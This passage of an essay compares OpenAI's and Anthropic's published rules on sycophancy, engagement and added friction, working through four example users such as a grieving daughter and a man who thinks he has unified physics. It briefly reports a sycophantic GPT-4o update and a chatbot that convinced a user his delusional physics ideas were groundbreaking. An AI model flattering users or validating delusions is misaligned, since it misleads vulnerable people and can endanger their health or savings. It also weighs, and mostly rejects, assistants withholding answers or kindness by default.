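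These rules date from October 2025. According to OpenAI's release notes, the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false premises and relate to teenagers. The notes list no change to the levels in the table.

OpenAI says the assistant may not pursue revenue as a goal, and that its questions should help the user, not merely keep the conversation going. It also tells the assistant not to wrap up a conversation the user hasn't ended. An assistant that closed the chat to send people back to their friends would break this rule.

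Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be diplomatic without being dishonest, and treats deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a failure of honesty. It also says Claude shouldn't encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give that support while helping them find other sources of support.

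Anthropic leaves Claude to judge what somebody's genuine interest is and which kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection. OpenAI gives its models less room to act on their own idea of what is good. It explains in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously because it values human autonomy. Its models still have to decide when a request conflicts with a user's long-term goal and how many reminders become nagging.

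Neither company tells its assistant to limit true and kind remarks. But an assistant may not follow its written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic even though OpenAI's own rules prohibited this.

### Four cases

The table sets out what four positions would recommend for four users.

| User | Give people what they ask for | Be honest and add no other friction | Serve the user's considered goals | Add friction by default |
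|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarrelled with their sister and wants to hear they were right | Agree, and draft the angry text | Sympathise, but don't declare the sister wrong on one side's evidence | Do the same, then help with making peace if they want that | Ask for the sister's version before giving a view |
| Grieving at two in the morning | Give any reassurance requested | Comfort them without claiming what nobody can know | Comfort them, and mention other people if they want more company | Keep replies short and suggest calling someone |
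| Student who wants the answer | Give the solution | Give the correct solution | Give hints if they are trying to learn | Require an attempt first |
| Believes they have revolutionised physics | Agree | Say that the evidence doesn't support this | Say so, and address any danger to their health or savings | Challenge every claim |

In the sister's case, honesty and the user's considered goals support nearly the same reply, one that offers sympathy without judging the sister. Anthropic likewise says Claude shouldn't give overconfident verdicts. The assistant may help by asking how the sister would tell the story, but it has no good reason to withhold sympathy until the user answers.

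If the sister had broken a promise to drive, the assistant should say the user was right to be angry. If the user is afraid of her because she has hit them before, asking them to see her side could push them back towards danger. If they have already apologised and are still lying awake over it, they may need reassurance more than further criticism.

A user whose mother died in March writes that she should have called the doctor sooner, and asks the assistant to tell her it wasn't her fault. The assistant can't promise that an earlier call would have made no difference. But if her account supports it, the assistant can say that she is judging her decision by what she learned later.

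OpenAI warns against unrealistic reassurance in conversations about mental health, but says the assistant should never change the subject or quit the conversation. This would rule out a message limit in these conversations. In a similar example from OpenAI, a user whose father died last year thinks their friends are tired of hearing about it. The recommended reply suggests a support group, a journal or planting a tree in his memory, while still offering to listen.

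Friction by default works worst in this case. Few people have a friend they can call at that hour, and a cool reply could hurt her badly. Cai and colleagues' condition about the user's state of mind would also rule out antagonism, even if she had once agreed to it. If she has written every night since March and started ignoring her brother's calls, the assistant has a reason to mention him but not to be colder. If she says she doesn't want to live, it should urge her to contact a crisis line or someone nearby at once, even though she asked only for comfort.

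OpenAI describes a developer who has set up the assistant as an algebra tutor and told it to give only hints. If a student tells it to ignore those instructions and solve the problem, it should keep guiding them. The student wants an answer, not praise, and honesty gives the assistant no reason to withhold a correct one. The decision depends on what the student is trying to do and who has a say in it. Here the developer decided on hints, so the assistant isn't imposing its own view of what builds character.

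In an ordinary chat nobody has given that instruction, and the student can leave a study mode at any time. OpenAI tells the assistant to assume by default that users want to learn, which is a reason to offer a hint but a weak reason to refuse the solution. Age may also matter. OpenAI says in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults, but the protections listed in its release notes mostly concern dangers such as self-harm, not homework.

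The case for giving a hint is stronger if the student has an exam on Friday. If the student has already spent an hour stuck on one step, it makes more sense to show them that step. The user may also be a father checking his daughter's homework, who needs only the solution.

The last user has slept little for several nights. He believes he has unified physics with a chatbot's help, and wants to hear that his theory is revolutionary. Nautilus mentions a New York Times report of a chatbot that convinced a user his delusional ideas about physics were groundbreaking. Deferring to the user looks worst here, because his ability to weigh praise is in doubt. Anthropic uses a scale to rate how far a conversation might distort someone's sense of reality. It treats validating questionable beliefs as serious and confirming delusional ones as worse, with vulnerability and dependence on the assistant amplifying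 the risk.

Deciding how much to push is harder. In OpenAI's examples, the assistant's response depends on the user's condition. If someone insists that the Earth is flat, the assistant says that the scientific consensus is otherwise and that it isn't there to persuade them. If someone thinks newscasters can read their thoughts, it asks whether there were times when the broadcast didn't match their thoughts. If the belief is causing distress, it suggests talking to a clinician or someone they trust.

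Another user hasn't slept for two nights and wants a flight to Iceland tomorrow to "connect the final dots". In OpenAI's recommended reply, the assistant urges them to rest and talk to someone, and doesn't look for flights. It withholds practical help as well as agreement because of a judgment about what is good for the user. Among these examples, this is the clearest exception to letting adults make their own decisions. It is defensible because the user shows signs of being temporarily unable to weigh the decision, but it would be hard to justify the same response to a well-rested person who wants to see the Northern Lights.

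The same caution applies to the physicist. If he sleeps well, has a job and wants criticism, he needs someone to point out the missing derivation, and treating him as ill would be insulting. If specialists check the theory and it holds up, he deserves the praise. If he plans to empty his savings tomorrow to publish it, the assistant should raise that before the physics. Mockery is a poor choice in any of these cases because it may humiliate him without making the error clearer.

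### Defaults, opt-in modes and disclosed friction

A default applies to everyone, including people who would never have chosen it. Declining to endorse unwarranted claims is a suitable default because the assistant can do it without deciding how the user should live. Whether making people earn replies helps them depends on facts about the user that the assistant usually doesn't know, so it is not a suitable default.

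Making the mode opt-in largely answers the charge of paternalism. A novelist can ask for harsh criticism of a draft, and a student can ask for hints only. But the people who would benefit most may never turn it on. Users' wishes can also change after they opt in. A novelist who asked for harsh criticism on Sunday may not want it on Wednesday, after losing their job.

Cai and colleagues' emergency stop creates another problem, because a user who chooses friction while calm may not want to be able to cancel it with one tap during a quarrel. The stop should take priority if a mode could cause real distress. If the worst likely result is irritation, a user can reasonably choose to lock the mode on for a fixed period, with an exception for emergencies.

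Disclosed friction lets the assistant suggest that people make an effort even if they haven't chosen a mode. The assistant says what it is asking for and why, and the user can decline. It might say, "I can write this text now. You said you wanted to stop losing your temper with her, so would you like to try the first line yourself?" Many users will skip the exercise, so disclosed friction will probably change behaviour less than a hidden obstacle would. But a hurried or disabled user loses only the seconds it takes to say no. To avoid becoming a nuisance, the assistant should make the offer once and drop it if the user declines.

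Withholding kindness doesn't fit this arrangement. The assistant would have to tell the user, for example, that it had something kind and true to say about how they had looked after their father, but was withholding it so that they would ring a friend. That explanation would reveal most of the kind message and also insult the user. If the user would be better off ringing a friend, the assistant can say the kind thing and suggest the call.
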